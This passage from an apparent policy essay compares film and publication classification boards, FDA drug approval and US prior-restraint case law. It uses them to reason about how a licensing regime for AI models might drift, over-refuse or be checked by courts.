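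The producers got an interim court order on 6 March, and *Inxeba* returned to mainstream cinemas on 9 March (Channel24, *Inxeba to return to cinemas on Friday following court ruling*, 2018). On 28 June Judge Joseph Raulinga set aside the X18 rating. He held that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over the appeal and that the proper remedy was judicial review (Venter, *Court sets aside Inxeba's X-rating reclassification*, 2018). The tribunal had also failed to give the producer and distributor a proper chance to take part. The producers won only on procedure, and BusinessLIVE's *Inxeba movie being classified pornography overturned by High Count on procedural grounds* (2018) reports that the judge also thought the film violated the dignity of Xhosa people and was harmful to sixteen-year-olds.

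Parliament responded to cases of this kind with a 2019 amendment, in force since March 2022. Any member of the public who is offended by a rating may now apply for reclassification, which gives objectors a clearer right to complain. The board must ask the distributor for its views before deciding, so a future film-maker would get the hearing that the makers of *Inxeba* did not.

The amendment's larger change was to extend the board's powers to the internet. "Distribute" now includes streaming, and a "publication" includes almost any online content. The Act defines "harmful" as causing "emotional, psychological or moral distress to a person", a far looser test than the grounds for refusing a film. Commercial services such as Netflix can pay for accreditation and rate their own catalogues under the board's guidelines, and the board can issue take-down notices over prohibited content posted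 by private individuals. Licensed broadcasters and members of the Press Council have exemptions. In the Film and Publication Board's *2022 / 2023 Abridged Annual Report*, the board's chairperson wrote that the change had made the board "a fully-fledged regulator" with power to license online distribution.

The board has used the new powers. In September 2026 it announced fines of R16.175 million against 21 distributors, mostly over online content (Malinga, 2026, *Online content crackdown nets R16m in fines*). The penalties started at R150,000 for distributing films or games without registration. The board has also pursued small operators. *FPB v TV YaBantu* (Film and Publication Board, 2026) concerns a website offering indigenous African films. The board checked the register of companies and did not find the website's operator.

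On 2 November 2026 the board refused to classify *Hebrews to Negroes*, a film that calls the Holocaust a falsehood. According to SAnews' *FPB refuses to classify film ‘Hebrews to Negroes’* (2026), the board found that the film advocated hatred and incited harm, which is one of the Act's grounds for refusal. It also said that a genuine documentary "must adhere to historical accuracy". The Act does not contain that requirement, and applying it means the board has to decide which account of history is correct. That is easy with Holocaust denial but would be harder with most disputes about South Africa's own past.

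The Film and Publication Board's *Annual Performance Plan 2026/27* (2026) contains a plainer example of drift. Under the heading of the environment, it suggests that the board may need to consider how films portray climate change and similar themes, so that they "align with national values and global sustainability commitments". The Act contains no such ground, and the plan is not a binding rule. But someone at a board meant to protect children thought that messages about sustainability might fall within its remit. The plan also acknowledges that the board may not yet have the legal or technical means to regulate everything online.

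### India

India's Central Board of Film Certification has a much broader test. It may not certify a film that is against the sovereignty or security of India, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, decency or morality, that involves defamation or contempt of court, or that is likely to incite an offence. Most of this list comes from the clause of the constitution that permits limits on free speech, so the test is hard to challenge as too vague. The government also issues guidelines to the board.

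The film-maker K. A. Abbas challenged the system over *A Tale of Four Cities*, a short documentary about rich and poor that included scenes of Bombay's red-light district. He wanted a certificate for all audiences, but the board offered only an adult one. On appeal, the government offered him the wider certificate if he cut the red-light scenes. Abbas went to the Supreme Court, where the government promised the certificate without cuts. He continued the case as a challenge to pre-censorship itself and lost.

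In *K.A. Abbas v Union of India*, decided in September 1970, India's Supreme Court held that films stir the emotions more deeply than other arts, so the state may examine films, but not books, before release. The judges were less satisfied with the procedure, which had no adequate time limit and sent appeals to the government. During the hearing the government promised to introduce time limits and an independent appeal tribunal, which opened in 1983.

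In June 2016 the revising committee of India's film board demanded thirteen changes to *Udta Punjab*, a film about drug addiction in the state of Punjab, where an election was due in early 2017. The changes included removing references to Punjab, to several of its towns and to elections. The producers went to the Bombay High Court. On 13 June the judges allowed only one cut, to a scene in which a singer urinates on a crowd, and required a revised disclaimer. They ordered the board to issue an adult certificate within 48 hours, and the film opened on 17 June. Two days before it opened, a pirated copy marked "for censor" appeared online, which the board denied leaking.

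A production company with lawyers in Mumbai could get an answer within days, but for others the appeal tribunal was the practical route. The government had promised the tribunal in *Abbas* and took thirteen years to set it up. In January 2017 the board refused to certify *Lipstick Under My Burkha*, a film about four women's private lives, complaining in a letter that the story was "lady oriented". The tribunal ordered an adult certificate that April, with some cuts. In April 2021, less than forty years after setting up the tribunal, the government abolished it along with several others, arguing that such bodies had not necessarily made justice faster. Film-makers must now go to a High Court, which costs more and has a long queue of other cases.

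The government also published a draft bill in 2021 that would have let it send certified films back to the board. Film-makers protested, and Parliament's 2023 amendment instead removed an old power to review the board's decisions. The Supreme Court had already ruled that power unconstitutional for certified films. The amendment also split the parental-guidance category by age, at 7, 13 and 16. It made certificates permanent instead of valid for ten years, so distributors do not have to worry about displeasing the board before a renewal, as British cinema owners did every year. Streaming services fall under separate 2021 rules, which do not require the board's certificate.

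In reply to an information request, the board said it had refused certificates to 793 films, 586 of them Indian, between January 2000 and March 2016. That is about fifty a year. The number understates the board's influence because it leaves out films like *Udta Punjab*, which the board was willing to pass after cuts.

### Australia

Australia's classification code begins with the principle that adults should be able to read, hear, see and play what they want. But the Classification Board must refuse classification to material that deals with matters such as sex, drug misuse, crime, cruelty or violence in a way that offends generally accepted standards of morality, decency and propriety so seriously that it should not be classified. It must also refuse material that promotes crime or instructs people in committing it. State and territory laws make it an offence to sell or publicly show refused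 material.

Until 2013, films in Australia could have an R 18+ rating, but the highest category for computer games was MA 15+. The board therefore had to refuse any game that was too strong for a fifteen-year-old, even if the same content would have been unremarkable in a film for adults. In July 2008 it refused *Fallout 3*, in which players could use morphine. The developer changed the drug's name to "Med-X", and the game passed. In September 2009 the board refused the zombie game *Left 4 Dead 2* because of its violence. The Review Board upheld the refusal in October, and Australians got a version with less gore. The original received an R 18+ rating in 2014.

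The board was applying the rules as written and had no power to create an adult category. Creating one required the agreement of the federal government and every state and territory, and South Australia's attorney-general, Michael Atkinson, opposed it until he left the post in 2010. A public consultation drew nearly 60,000 submissions, about 98 per cent of them in favour of an adult rating. Gamers and retailers had campaigned for responses, so the submissions were not a fair sample of opinion, but they did show how few people would organise to oppose the change. The new category came into force on 1 January 2013. A licensing system for AI models would have the same defect if it offered only full release or refusal, with no intermediate option such as hosted access for vetted users.

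Adding the R 18+ category did not end refusals. In March 2021 the board refused to classify the detective game *Disco Elysium: The Final Cut* under a rule against rewarding drug use, because drugs improve a character's abilities in the game. Two months later the Review Board rated it R 18+, noting that the game also showed the damage drugs do.

The refusal test now also matters to social media companies, because Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can order the removal of material that would fail it. In May 2026 X Corp, which runs the social network X, asked the Classification Review Board to reconsider the refusal of a film known only by an eSafety investigation number. Two of the three members upheld the refusal, while the third, applying the same test, would have allowed adults to see the film, according to the board's *Decision and reasons for decision* (2026).

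Australia's board now makes only some of the decisions. Australian Classification's *Latest classification decisions* shows that in February 2026 an accredited classifier rated the film *Scream 7*, while an automated questionnaire rated the game *Cubeez!*. When Australia first tried the questionnaire in 2015, it refused more than 200 mobile games in about four months. *Update to modernise and harmonise classification guidelines 2025* (2026), a government-commissioned review by Mettlesome and Social Research Centre, has proposed further reform of the guidelines. Australia's boards publish a yearly breakdown of their decisions by category, so refusals are easier to track there than in countries where researchers have to request the figures.

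### New Zealand

New Zealand's Classification Office, headed by the Chief Censor, can ban a publication as "objectionable" if it deals with matters such as sex, horror, crime, cruelty or violence in a way that makes its availability likely to be "injurious to the public good". Some material is automatically objectionable, including anything that promotes the sexual exploitation of children. For other material, the Office must weigh factors such as the work's dominant effect, merit and likely audience.

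In the 1990s, New Zealand's Board of Review came close to treating "injurious to the public good" as a licence to ban anything. It banned two videos from an American religious group that attacked gay rights and blamed gay men for the spread of AIDS. In *Living Word Distributors* (2000), the Court of Appeal overturned the ban. The judges held that the test applied only to the subjects listed in the first half of the same sentence, which the board had more or less ignored. The videos expressed opinions about homosexuality and did not depict sex, so nobody needed to ask whether they injured the public good.

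A later case shows how much harm a temporary power can do. *Into the River*, Ted Dawe's novel for teenagers, which contains sex, drugs and swearing, won New Zealand's main prize for children's books in 2013. After a complaint, the Classification Office left it unrestricted, but the Board of Review limited it to readers of 14 and over. The Office reconsidered in August 2015 and removed the age limit. Family First, a conservative campaign group, asked for another review. On 3 September the Board's president, Don Mathieson, made an interim order forbidding anyone to supply the book until the Board had met.

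The order went further than any earlier decision on the book. One person had issued it, and it banned the prizewinning novel for readers of all ages while a committee was still considering whether thirteen-year-olds should read it. Libraries and shops removed the book from their shelves, and an individual who supplied a copy risked a fine of NZ$3,000. On 14 October, after six weeks, the full Board lifted the order and imposed no restriction, with Mathieson dissenting.

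Speed was more useful after 15 March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook. The Chief Censor, David Shanks, classified the video as objectionable within days, which made clear to internet companies, journalists and the police that sharing it was a serious crime. That June, a court sentenced a Christchurch businessman to 21 months in prison for distributing it. Shanks also banned the gunman's manifesto on 23 March. Critics thought the public should be able to read it, and their objection was stronger than any to the video ban because the manifesto was a political text. Shanks argued that it was designed to inspire further attacks, and the Board of Review upheld the ban in August. Researchers and journalists could apply for exemptions.

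Parliament responded by making fast decisions easier. Since February 2022 the Chief Censor has been able to make urgent interim classifications, which last at most 20 working days, and government inspectors have been able to issue take-down notices. The fixed time limit is an improvement on the order against *Into the River*, which lasted until the Board reached a decision.

### Vague tests, appointed judges and slow appeals

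South Africa has the most precise grounds for refusing a film outright, and they closely follow the kinds of speech that its constitution leaves unprotected. Its tribunal still restricted *Inxeba* to sex shops, partly because of a public uproar. New Zealand's test looks the vaguest, but its Court of Appeal confined "the public good" to a short list of subjects. A clear test seems to help mainly when a distributor can get a court to enforce it. India's test is both broad and constitutionally secure, so in *Udta Punjab* the judges reviewed the board's demands one at a time.

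The four boards are closer in formal independence than their records suggest, since governments choose the members of all four and provide most of the money. New Zealand's Classification Office budgeted for NZ$3.3 million of its NZ$4.2 million income to come from the Crown, according to its *Statement of Performance Expectations 2025/26*. South Africa's board earned a little over R20 million of its own in 2024/25, including R18 million from agreements with online distributors, according to the Film and Publication Board's *FPB Annual Report* (2025). Parliament gave the board its larger role without extra funding, so the board has a reason to register as many online distributors as it can. India's government had the most direct control until 2023, because the statute let it intervene in individual decisions.

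The fastest remedy was usually a court that treated the case as urgent. The Bombay High Court cleared *Udta Punjab* for release about a week after the board demanded cuts. *Inxeba* was out of mainstream cinemas for more than three weeks at the start of its run, and the final judgment took over four months. These were famous films with determined backers, but a small distributor whose film loses a few scenes, or gets a higher age rating than it deserves, will often accept the decision. In 2020/21 South African distributors appealed against only two decisions, both about animated films for children, according to the Film and Publication Board's *FPB Annual Report Presentation* (2021). So few appeals may mean that distributors were content, or that an appeal cost more than a better rating was worth.

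### What the boards do well

Most of a board's work is giving age ratings that nobody disputes. South Africa's board made 716 classification decisions in 2024/25 and issued 84.2 per cent of them within seven working days. A national board gives parents the same advice across the country, which British councils could not do before 1912, and lets a distributor deal with one office instead of dozens. Self-classification spreads the work further, but boards may check few of the ratings. The South African board asked for reports on 853 titles that streaming services had rated themselves, received 649 and checked 65.

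Publishing reasons also makes it easier to hold a board to account. Lawyers could attack the *Inxeba* decision in detail because the tribunal had written down its reasons, and the Australian Review Board recorded that its members had disagreed over X Corp's film. This accountability is the boards' best argument against leaving everything to private companies, because a platform that removes a video may give no reasons, and its users usually have no court to appeal to.

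The strongest argument for these boards concerns material that is a crime to possess. Somebody has to look at it, decide whether it meets the legal definition and testify in court, and the law has to protect that person. South Africa's Constitutional Court upheld the ban on possessing child pornography in October 2003, partly because the board could grant exemptions for good cause. In 2024/25 the board's child protection officers examined 508,724 items from 25 police cases. They identified 19,745 items as child sexual abuse material and found none in several of the cases.

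## Why do licensing bodies widen what they control, and what stops them?

South Africa's film board exists largely to protect children, yet its planners have suggested that it may need to consider how films portray climate change. That is drift, because the board's subject has widened. A licensing body can also become stricter while its purpose stays the same, by demanding more proof or tolerating less risk. *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 essay by the political scientist David Seidman, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it, approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. The agency's subject had not changed, but one official who could block applications distrusted the drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs on the market.

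An AI regulator could be strict without drifting beyond its original purpose. It might test only for help with weapons and still refuse nearly every model. It could also drift while approving every model on time, for example by first persuading developers to change how their models discuss an election. Quicker reviews would help with the refusals but would not stop the regulator from influencing what models say about the election.

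### Open-ended conditions and vague words

An official who can attach any condition to a licence seldom needs to refuse one, because accepting the condition costs the applicant less than a lawsuit or a lost season. By the next renewal the condition is ordinary practice, and adding another is easier. This is roughly how British councils went from regulating fire exits to regulating film content under the 1909 Act. The people with the most at stake, such as a film's distributor or a model's users, may not be parties to the licence.

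When a statute's criteria are vague, officials change how they interpret them while the text stays the same, sometimes for good reason. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. FDA officials still considered whether lifesaving drugs worked. George Larrick, the agency's commissioner, explained in 1964 that applying the dictionary definition of "safety" would have meant taking insulin off the market. A dangerous drug can be worth having if it keeps the patient alive, so officials could not judge its safety without looking at its benefits. Their wider reading made approval easier. In 1962 Congress made effectiveness a formal requirement for all new drugs. An AI regulator with a mandate only for "safety" would probably have to interpret the word broadly too, since many of the abilities that make a model dangerous also make it useful.

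### Blame and the two kinds of error

A regulator can approve something harmful, or refuse something that would have done no harm. Let p be the chance that a product causes serious harm, H the cost of that harm, and D the cost of wrongly withholding a harmless product. Approval has an expected cost of pH. Refusal has an expected cost of (1 − p)D, because the public loses D only if the product was harmless. The regulator should therefore refuse when

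pH > (1 − p)D, or equivalently p > D/(H + D).

If H is 100 and D is 10, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9 per cent. If an official takes the full blame for harm but feels only a tenth of D, because people rarely complain about a product they never had, the official's threshold falls to 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The official then keeps products with a risk between 1 and 9 per cent off the market, although the public would be better off with them. All the numbers here and in the table are illustrative.

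| Who decides | H as felt | D as felt | Refuses above |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official who weighs both costs in full | 100 | 10 | 9.1% |
| An official who feels a tenth of D | 100 | 1 | 1.0% |
| An official who feels a tenth of H | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| An official who weighs both in full, where the harm is 100 times worse | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |

If a model really could help someone start an epidemic, an impartial official should refuse a license even when the risk is very small, so a low threshold is not in itself a sign of timidity. An official might feel only a tenth of H because their budget depends on the applicants, or because they expect to leave the job before any harm appears.

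The model treats p as known and leaves out everything between approval and refusal, such as further tests or a limited release. It also explains strictness better than drift, but it can produce drift if officials start counting other things that could get them into trouble. If a product has a 2 per cent chance of serious harm, approval has an expected loss of 2 and refusal 9.8, so the official should approve. If there is also a 50 per cent chance of a scandal over lawful but offensive content, which the official counts as a loss of 20, the expected loss from approval rises to 12. The official then refuses, and may well describe the decision as caution about safety.

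### What drug regulators get wrong

There is good evidence that the FDA in the 1970s was blamed more for approving drugs than for failing to approve them. Alexander Schmidt, then its commissioner, said that the agency could not find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market, received a medal from President Kennedy. She deserved it, because thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad, but an official who promptly approves a useful drug can expect no such recognition.

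The people whom a refusal harms are hard to identify, as the economist Sam Peltzman found at Senate hearings in 1973. He had estimated that the 1962 drug rules saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300–400 million through fewer new drugs and less information. Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged him to name one significant drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman replied that he was not a pharmacologist, and that his case depended as much on drugs nobody had developed, which no one could list. An FDA official testified that he knew of no drug of the kind Nelson described that was "known to be safe and effective". Seidman points out that this was close to a tautology, because the FDA decided which drugs counted as safe and effective.

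The pharmacologist William Wardell did name drugs when he compared Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971, and he concluded that America had lost more than it gained by being more cautious. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval*, a report by Congress's auditors, likewise found that approval took 20 months on average, 17 of them at the FDA, and that some important drugs had won approval sooner abroad. Such comparisons depend on when they are made, however. One of the British drugs cited against the FDA was practolol, a heart drug that suited some patients with asthma. Its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s after it damaged some patients' eyes.

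Even a fixed standard can be too strict in some cases and too lax in others. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated how high a chance of approving an ineffective drug a clinical trial should allow, given the severity of the disease and the harm of rejecting a drug that works. The usual limit is 2.5 per cent. They put the best limit at 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose, 16.6 per cent for cirrhosis, and 1.2 per cent for prostate cancer. (These are the chances that an ineffective drug passes its trial, not values of p in the model above.) The results depend on how harmful they took each error to be, and they assumed that ineffective drugs also have side effects.

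Other research suggests that the FDA has been too lenient. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards reviews, and the agency must meet deadlines for nine in ten applications or risk losing the money. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines. Among drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that officials had too little time at the end to settle warnings and plans for managing risk.

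The finding that drugs approved just before FDA deadlines have more safety problems is disputed. Carpenter had already corrected an earlier study after the FDA found mistakes in it. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected figures, in which 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, against 5 per cent of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs against 11, so reclassifying a few cases would change the ratio considerably. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2011 analysis also contained errors and left out obvious confounding variables. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA. Difficult drugs may also simply take longer to review, although Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease and for how many earlier drugs treated it.

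The consumer group Public Citizen made a related complaint in 1998, when companies had withdrawn a record three drugs within a year. It argued that data from before approval had raised significant safety concerns about all three. Deadlines and fees don't prove that the industry had captured the agency, and Carpenter rejected a portrait of the FDA as passive in a letter to the New York Review of Books. But the model's second row clearly doesn't always hold. Officials will tend to delay if Congress punishes them for approvals, and to approve if they lose money by delaying. Deadlines protect applicants from a slow censor, but they may put the public at risk when the product can injure people.

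### Applicants who censor themselves

Officials see only what applicants submit. Applicants learn what causes delay and leave it out, along with anything that looks similar, so the limits can tighten in practice even if no official tightens them.

Economists have measured this in Hollywood. The film industry's trade association, the Hays Office, adopted moral rules called the Production Code in 1930 and enforced them much more strictly from July 1934. The big studios controlled the leading cinemas, so a film without the office's approval had little chance of a wide release, even though the Code was not a state licence.

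Jia and Strömberg (2025), in *Moral Regulation and Cultural Production*, tested whether American films changed suddenly when enforcement tightened, using films from other countries as a comparison group. They used a language model to score summaries of the films for compliance with the Code. The blogger himaginary (2025) reproduces two of the scores. *Baby Face* (1933), in which a working-class woman gets ahead by seduction and goes unpunished, scored 2. *All About Eve* (1950), which portrays scheming but condemns it, scored 8.

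Compliance among American films rose sharply after 1935 and stayed high for two decades. Dramas, which complied less, gave way to Westerns and action films, and compliance also rose within each genre. Protagonists became less likely to be women or working class, and the films' politics became more conservative. Jia and Strömberg say such spillovers are often unintended. If so, rules about morals changed the politics of American films partly because producers moved towards safer stories.

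The scores are rough because a plot summary leaves out most of what a censor would notice. Senses of Cinema also calls it a myth that the Code existed only on paper for its first four years. If the Code was already being enforced then, the jump in the 1930s measures a tightening of enforcement, and the Code's whole effect may have been larger. Pressures other than licensing contributed later. Tan and Wang find that progressive films declined in the McCarthy era, when accusations of communism set back the careers of actors and screenwriters for a decade or more.

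A more recent example is China, where the state decides which foreign films cinemas may show. PEN America's *Made in Hollywood, Censored by Beijing* (2020) argues that the size of the Chinese market gives officials influence over decisions inside American studios. The Atlanta Fed (2022), summarising a working paper, reports that studios made more science fiction and invested less in comedies and R-rated films. Studios may have made some of these changes for ordinary commercial reasons, since comedies often do poorly abroad.

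### Incumbents and spare capacity

Firms that already have a licence may come to value it, because they have paid for the lawyers and learned the forms, and a newcomer has not. Peltzman estimated that weaker competition under the 1962 drug rules cost about $50 million a year, on top of his other estimates. Maltby writes in *The Production Code and the Hays Office* that Hollywood's self-regulation also owed more to economics than to the content of films. Incumbents can often help widen controls without asking for them, simply by no longer opposing them, since the extra cost falls harder on competitors.

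Licensing can also benefit political allies. PoliSciData's *Beyond Repression* summarises a study of the roughly 8,000 films that censors reviewed in Chile under Augusto Pinochet. The censors focused more on moral content than on politics, and the study interprets many of the bans as rewards for groups that supported the regime. Counting only bans on political films would therefore miss much of the political use of the licence.

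An office that already reads every script can check for other things with little extra work. *The Production Code and the Hays Office* recounts that when the Hays Office considered *His Girl Friday*, a comedy about newspaper reporters, in 1939, its concern was "industry policy" and it had few worries about morals. Newspaper publishers and editors had complained earlier in the decade about how films portrayed their profession, and the industry did not want to antagonise them. In Britain, it was likewise easier to have the existing film board classify videos than to set up a new agency, which would have needed premises, staff and a public argument about whether to have one.

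### What has narrowed licensing bodies

Courts have been most effective where the legislature gave them a limit to enforce. New Zealand's statute set such a limit, but the 1909 Act set none on the power to impose licence conditions. Courts also have less reason to favour censorship because they have other work to do, whereas a censor's business, as the US Supreme Court remarked in 1965, is to censor. However, courts do little about self-censorship, because a producer who drops a scene before applying has no decision to appeal against.

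Published reasons help outsiders challenge a regulator on its own terms. FDA officials dismissed Peltzman's economics but took Wardell seriously because he discussed particular drugs and the medical evidence for them. In September 1974 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau retracted the agency's earlier denials of a drug lag, and Wardell testified at the same hearings that the agency had improved markedly. Wardell had relied on comparing the United States with a country that had different rules. Nobody could make such a comparison for AI if the main AI-producing countries all adopted the same approval standard.

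Competing media can weaken a licence by making it expensive for the firms that support it. Television took much of Hollywood's family audience in the 1950s, so studios had less reason to support the Code's requirement that films be fit for everyone, and in 1968 the industry replaced the Code with age ratings. The effect lasts only while the new medium stays outside the licensing system. When streaming arrived, South Africa's legislators extended their board's powers to cover it.

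Public opinion has helped to loosen controls on sex and violence over several decades, but it can also help to tighten them quickly, as it did over *Inxeba* in South Africa.

A yearly licence, like those of British cinemas, makes the holder anxious to please the authority. If the licensing law itself expires, as the English press Act did, the authority has to answer to the legislature. But renewing a law doesn't necessarily narrow the regulator's powers. Congress renewed the drug-fee law in 1997, 2002 and 2007, and in 1997 it also shortened the FDA's deadline for reviewing ordinary drugs from twelve months to ten. The original law was a bargain among Congress, the FDA, drug companies and patient groups, all of which had reasons to want faster approvals.

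## When do courts treat a refused or revoked licence as censorship?

American judges can strike down a licensing statute as well as make the licensing body follow it, because the First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". For decades the Supreme Court did not apply the amendment to films, and in the early 1930s a federal appeals court refused to apply it to radio stations that had lost their licences. Judges in Europe and Latin America, who apply human rights treaties, have decided some very similar disputes in opposite ways.

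### How film came under the First Amendment

Ohio required distributors to submit every film to a board of censors, which could approve only those it judged to be "of a moral, educational or amusing and harmless character". A distributor sued and lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915). Justice McKenna wrote that showing films was "a business pure and simple" and not part of the press, and that films were capable of evil, all the more because people found them attractive. He rejected the distributor's complaint that "harmless" was too vague, writing that such general words get their precision from "the sense and experience of men".

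The company had to rely on Ohio's constitution because the Supreme Court did not begin applying the First Amendment's speech guarantees to the states until 1925. In 1931 the Court used them to protect a newspaper, Jay Near's *Saturday Press*. A Minnesota law let a judge close a "malicious, scandalous, and defamatory" paper as a public nuisance unless the publisher proved that its charges were true and that he had printed them with good motives. Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota* describes the *Saturday Press* as virulently antisemitic. The paper accused the Minneapolis police of conniving with gangsters, and its stories led to at least one gangster's conviction.

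The justices overturned the order against Near by five votes to four. Minnesota had no licenser, and the judge had acted only after several issues had appeared, but Chief Justice Hughes still found the arrangement "of the essence of censorship". If Near had libelled anyone, the remedy was a libel action. Hughes accepted that a government might stop some publications in advance, including troopship sailing dates, obscenity and incitement to violence. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States* notes that the Court did little to explain what counted as a prior restraint or when an exception would apply. Lawyers have argued about the exceptions ever since, including in 1979, when the government sued *The Progressive* over an article about the hydrogen bomb.

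Film gained First Amendment protection in 1952, in a case about a revoked licence. New York's censors had licensed *The Miracle*, a short Italian film, on 30 November 1950, and a cinema showed it for about eight weeks. The state's Board of Regents, which supervised the censors, received hundreds of letters and telegrams for and against it. Three of the regents watched the film and held a hearing. The film had not changed since it was licensed, but on 16 February 1951 the full board judged it "sacrilegious" and ordered the licence rescinded.

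In *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court treated New York's revocation of a film licence as a prior restraint, even though the state had first approved the film. Justice Clark rejected the argument that film was merely a business, noting that publishers also sell newspapers for profit. If films had a special capacity for evil, he wrote, that might affect how far a state could control them, but it could not justify "substantially unbridled censorship". A censor told to look for sacrilege would have no guide except "the most vocal and powerful orthodoxies". The ruling covered only bans on films judged "sacrilegious", and the justices left open whether a state could license films under a clear law against obscenity.

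A distributor then tried to end film licensing altogether. It applied for a Chicago permit to show *Don Juan* and paid the fee, but refused to let the censors see the film. In *Times Film Corp. v. City of Chicago* (1961), five U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the Constitution does not guarantee a right to show every film at least once, whatever it contains. They did not rule on Chicago's criteria or procedure, because the company had not challenged them.

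Chief Justice Warren's dissent lists films that American censors banned or cut using powers defended as a protection against obscenity. Chicago banned newsreel of its police shooting at pickets. It also banned Charlie Chaplin's satire of Hitler, apparently out of regard for the city's many German residents. Memphis banned a comedy because black and white children appeared in school together. Kansas cut a senator's speech against enlarging the Supreme Court. Warren took many of these examples from opponents of censorship, who naturally collected the worst cases, and New York's board interfered with only a little over 5 per cent of the films it saw in the year to June 1938. But he also pointed out that between 1952 and 1960 the Illinois courts never upheld Chicago's censors when an exhibitor appealed. Winning the case for *The Miracle* in Chicago took five years, and no cinema there ever showed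 the film.

### *Freedman v. Maryland*

In 1962 the company that had lost in Chicago joined Ronald Freedman, who owned a cinema in Baltimore, in a more careful challenge. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, they chose *Revenge at Daybreak*, an unobjectionable French film about the Irish revolution. Freedman showed it without submitting it to Maryland's censors and "invited arrest", as the Maryland Court of Appeals put it in *Freedman v. State*. Maryland admitted that it would have licensed the film, but convicted him for not submitting it.

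In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), Freedman accepted that a state might sometimes require exhibitors to submit films, but he objected to Maryland's procedure after submission, which he had never gone through. The state's judges said that he could challenge only the submission requirement, because that was the rule he had broken. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a person who could have had a licence "for the asking" may still challenge the whole licensing scheme when the state prosecutes him for not having one.

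Maryland's law set no deadline for the censors. An exhibitor who objected to their decision could ask at least two members of the same board to review the film again, then sue in a Baltimore court, then appeal to the state's highest court. In the only reported case with dates, the first court ruling took four months and the final ruling clearing the film took six. Maryland's highest court had ruled against the board in all three reported cases, so an exhibitor who persisted could expect to win. But few had reason to persist, because a cinema had little at stake in any one film and a distributor could skip Maryland and still show the film in most of the country. By then, only four states and a handful of cities were actively censoring films.

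Justice Brennan, writing for the Court, held that a state may require films in advance only with procedural safeguards. There are three:

1. The censor must prove that the film is something the Constitution does not protect. The exhibitor need not prove that it is protected.
2. Within a short period fixed by law, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court to stop the film. Any restraint before the judge rules may only preserve the status quo, and must last for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.
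3. The procedure must ensure a prompt final decision by a court.

The film behind the four-month delay was *The Man with the Golden Arm*, a 1955 drama about a heroin addict. Under the old law, the board could take as long as it liked to watch the film, and it then ordered a cut to a scene of drug-taking. United Artists, the distributor, had to sue and persuade the judges that the scene was lawful. Meanwhile, any cinema in the state that showed the scene risked conviction, although no court had ruled against the scene.

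After 1965 the board would have had a fixed number of days to watch the film. If it still wanted the cut, it would have had to sue United Artists and prove that the First Amendment did not protect a scene showing addiction as misery. It would probably have lost, and might not have tried. As a model for the timetable, Brennan pointed to a New York law on obscene books, which required a hearing one day after the two sides had set out their positions and a ruling within two days of the hearing's end. He also suggested letting distributors submit films early enough to settle any dispute before the advertised opening. Two days is realistic for a film, which a judge can watch in an afternoon, but few other licensed products can be examined so quickly.

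Brennan's phrase about the status quo is harder to apply to a licence that someone already holds. The status quo for an unreleased film is that nobody sees it. If a film is already eight weeks into its run, as *The Miracle* was, preserving the status quo would presumably mean keeping it in the cinema until a judge rules, but that question did not arise in *Freedman*.

Maryland rewrote its law to include the safeguards and kept licensing films until 1981. All the other states that still licensed films stopped within two years of *Freedman*, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Most evidently thought censorship was not worth running if they had to prove each case to a judge. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court enforced the rule against an Illinois film ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days for the administrative stage alone and did not ensure a prompt ruling from the trial court. Justices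 Douglas and Black had wanted *Freedman* to forbid film censors altogether, however fast they worked. India's Supreme Court in *K.A. Abbas* and South Africa's Constitutional Court in *Print Media* have also weighed the problem of delay.

### Vague powers, business licences and park permits

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down Maryland's procedure without deciding whether its criteria were too vague. It addressed vague criteria in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988). Lakewood let its mayor grant or refuse yearly permits for newspaper vending boxes on public property. The mayor had to give reasons for a refusal, but the city did not restrict what those reasons could be. The mayor could also attach any other terms the mayor considered "necessary and reasonable". The *Plain Dealer*, a Cleveland newspaper, sued without applying for a permit and won by four votes to three.

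Brennan, again writing for the majority, thought such a power did harm even if the mayor never abused it. A paper that depended on street sales might endorse the mayor at the next election to keep its boxes, which would leave a court no decision to review. If the mayor did refuse a permit out of spite, he could easily think of a respectable reason afterwards. The city asked the Court to assume that the mayor would act in good faith and consider only health, safety and welfare. Brennan refused, saying that those limits had to appear in the ordinance, in a binding interpretation of it or in well-established practice. Yearly renewal made the threat worse, since an official could judge what a paper would print next year by what it had already printed. Britain's 1909 cinema law had most of these defects.

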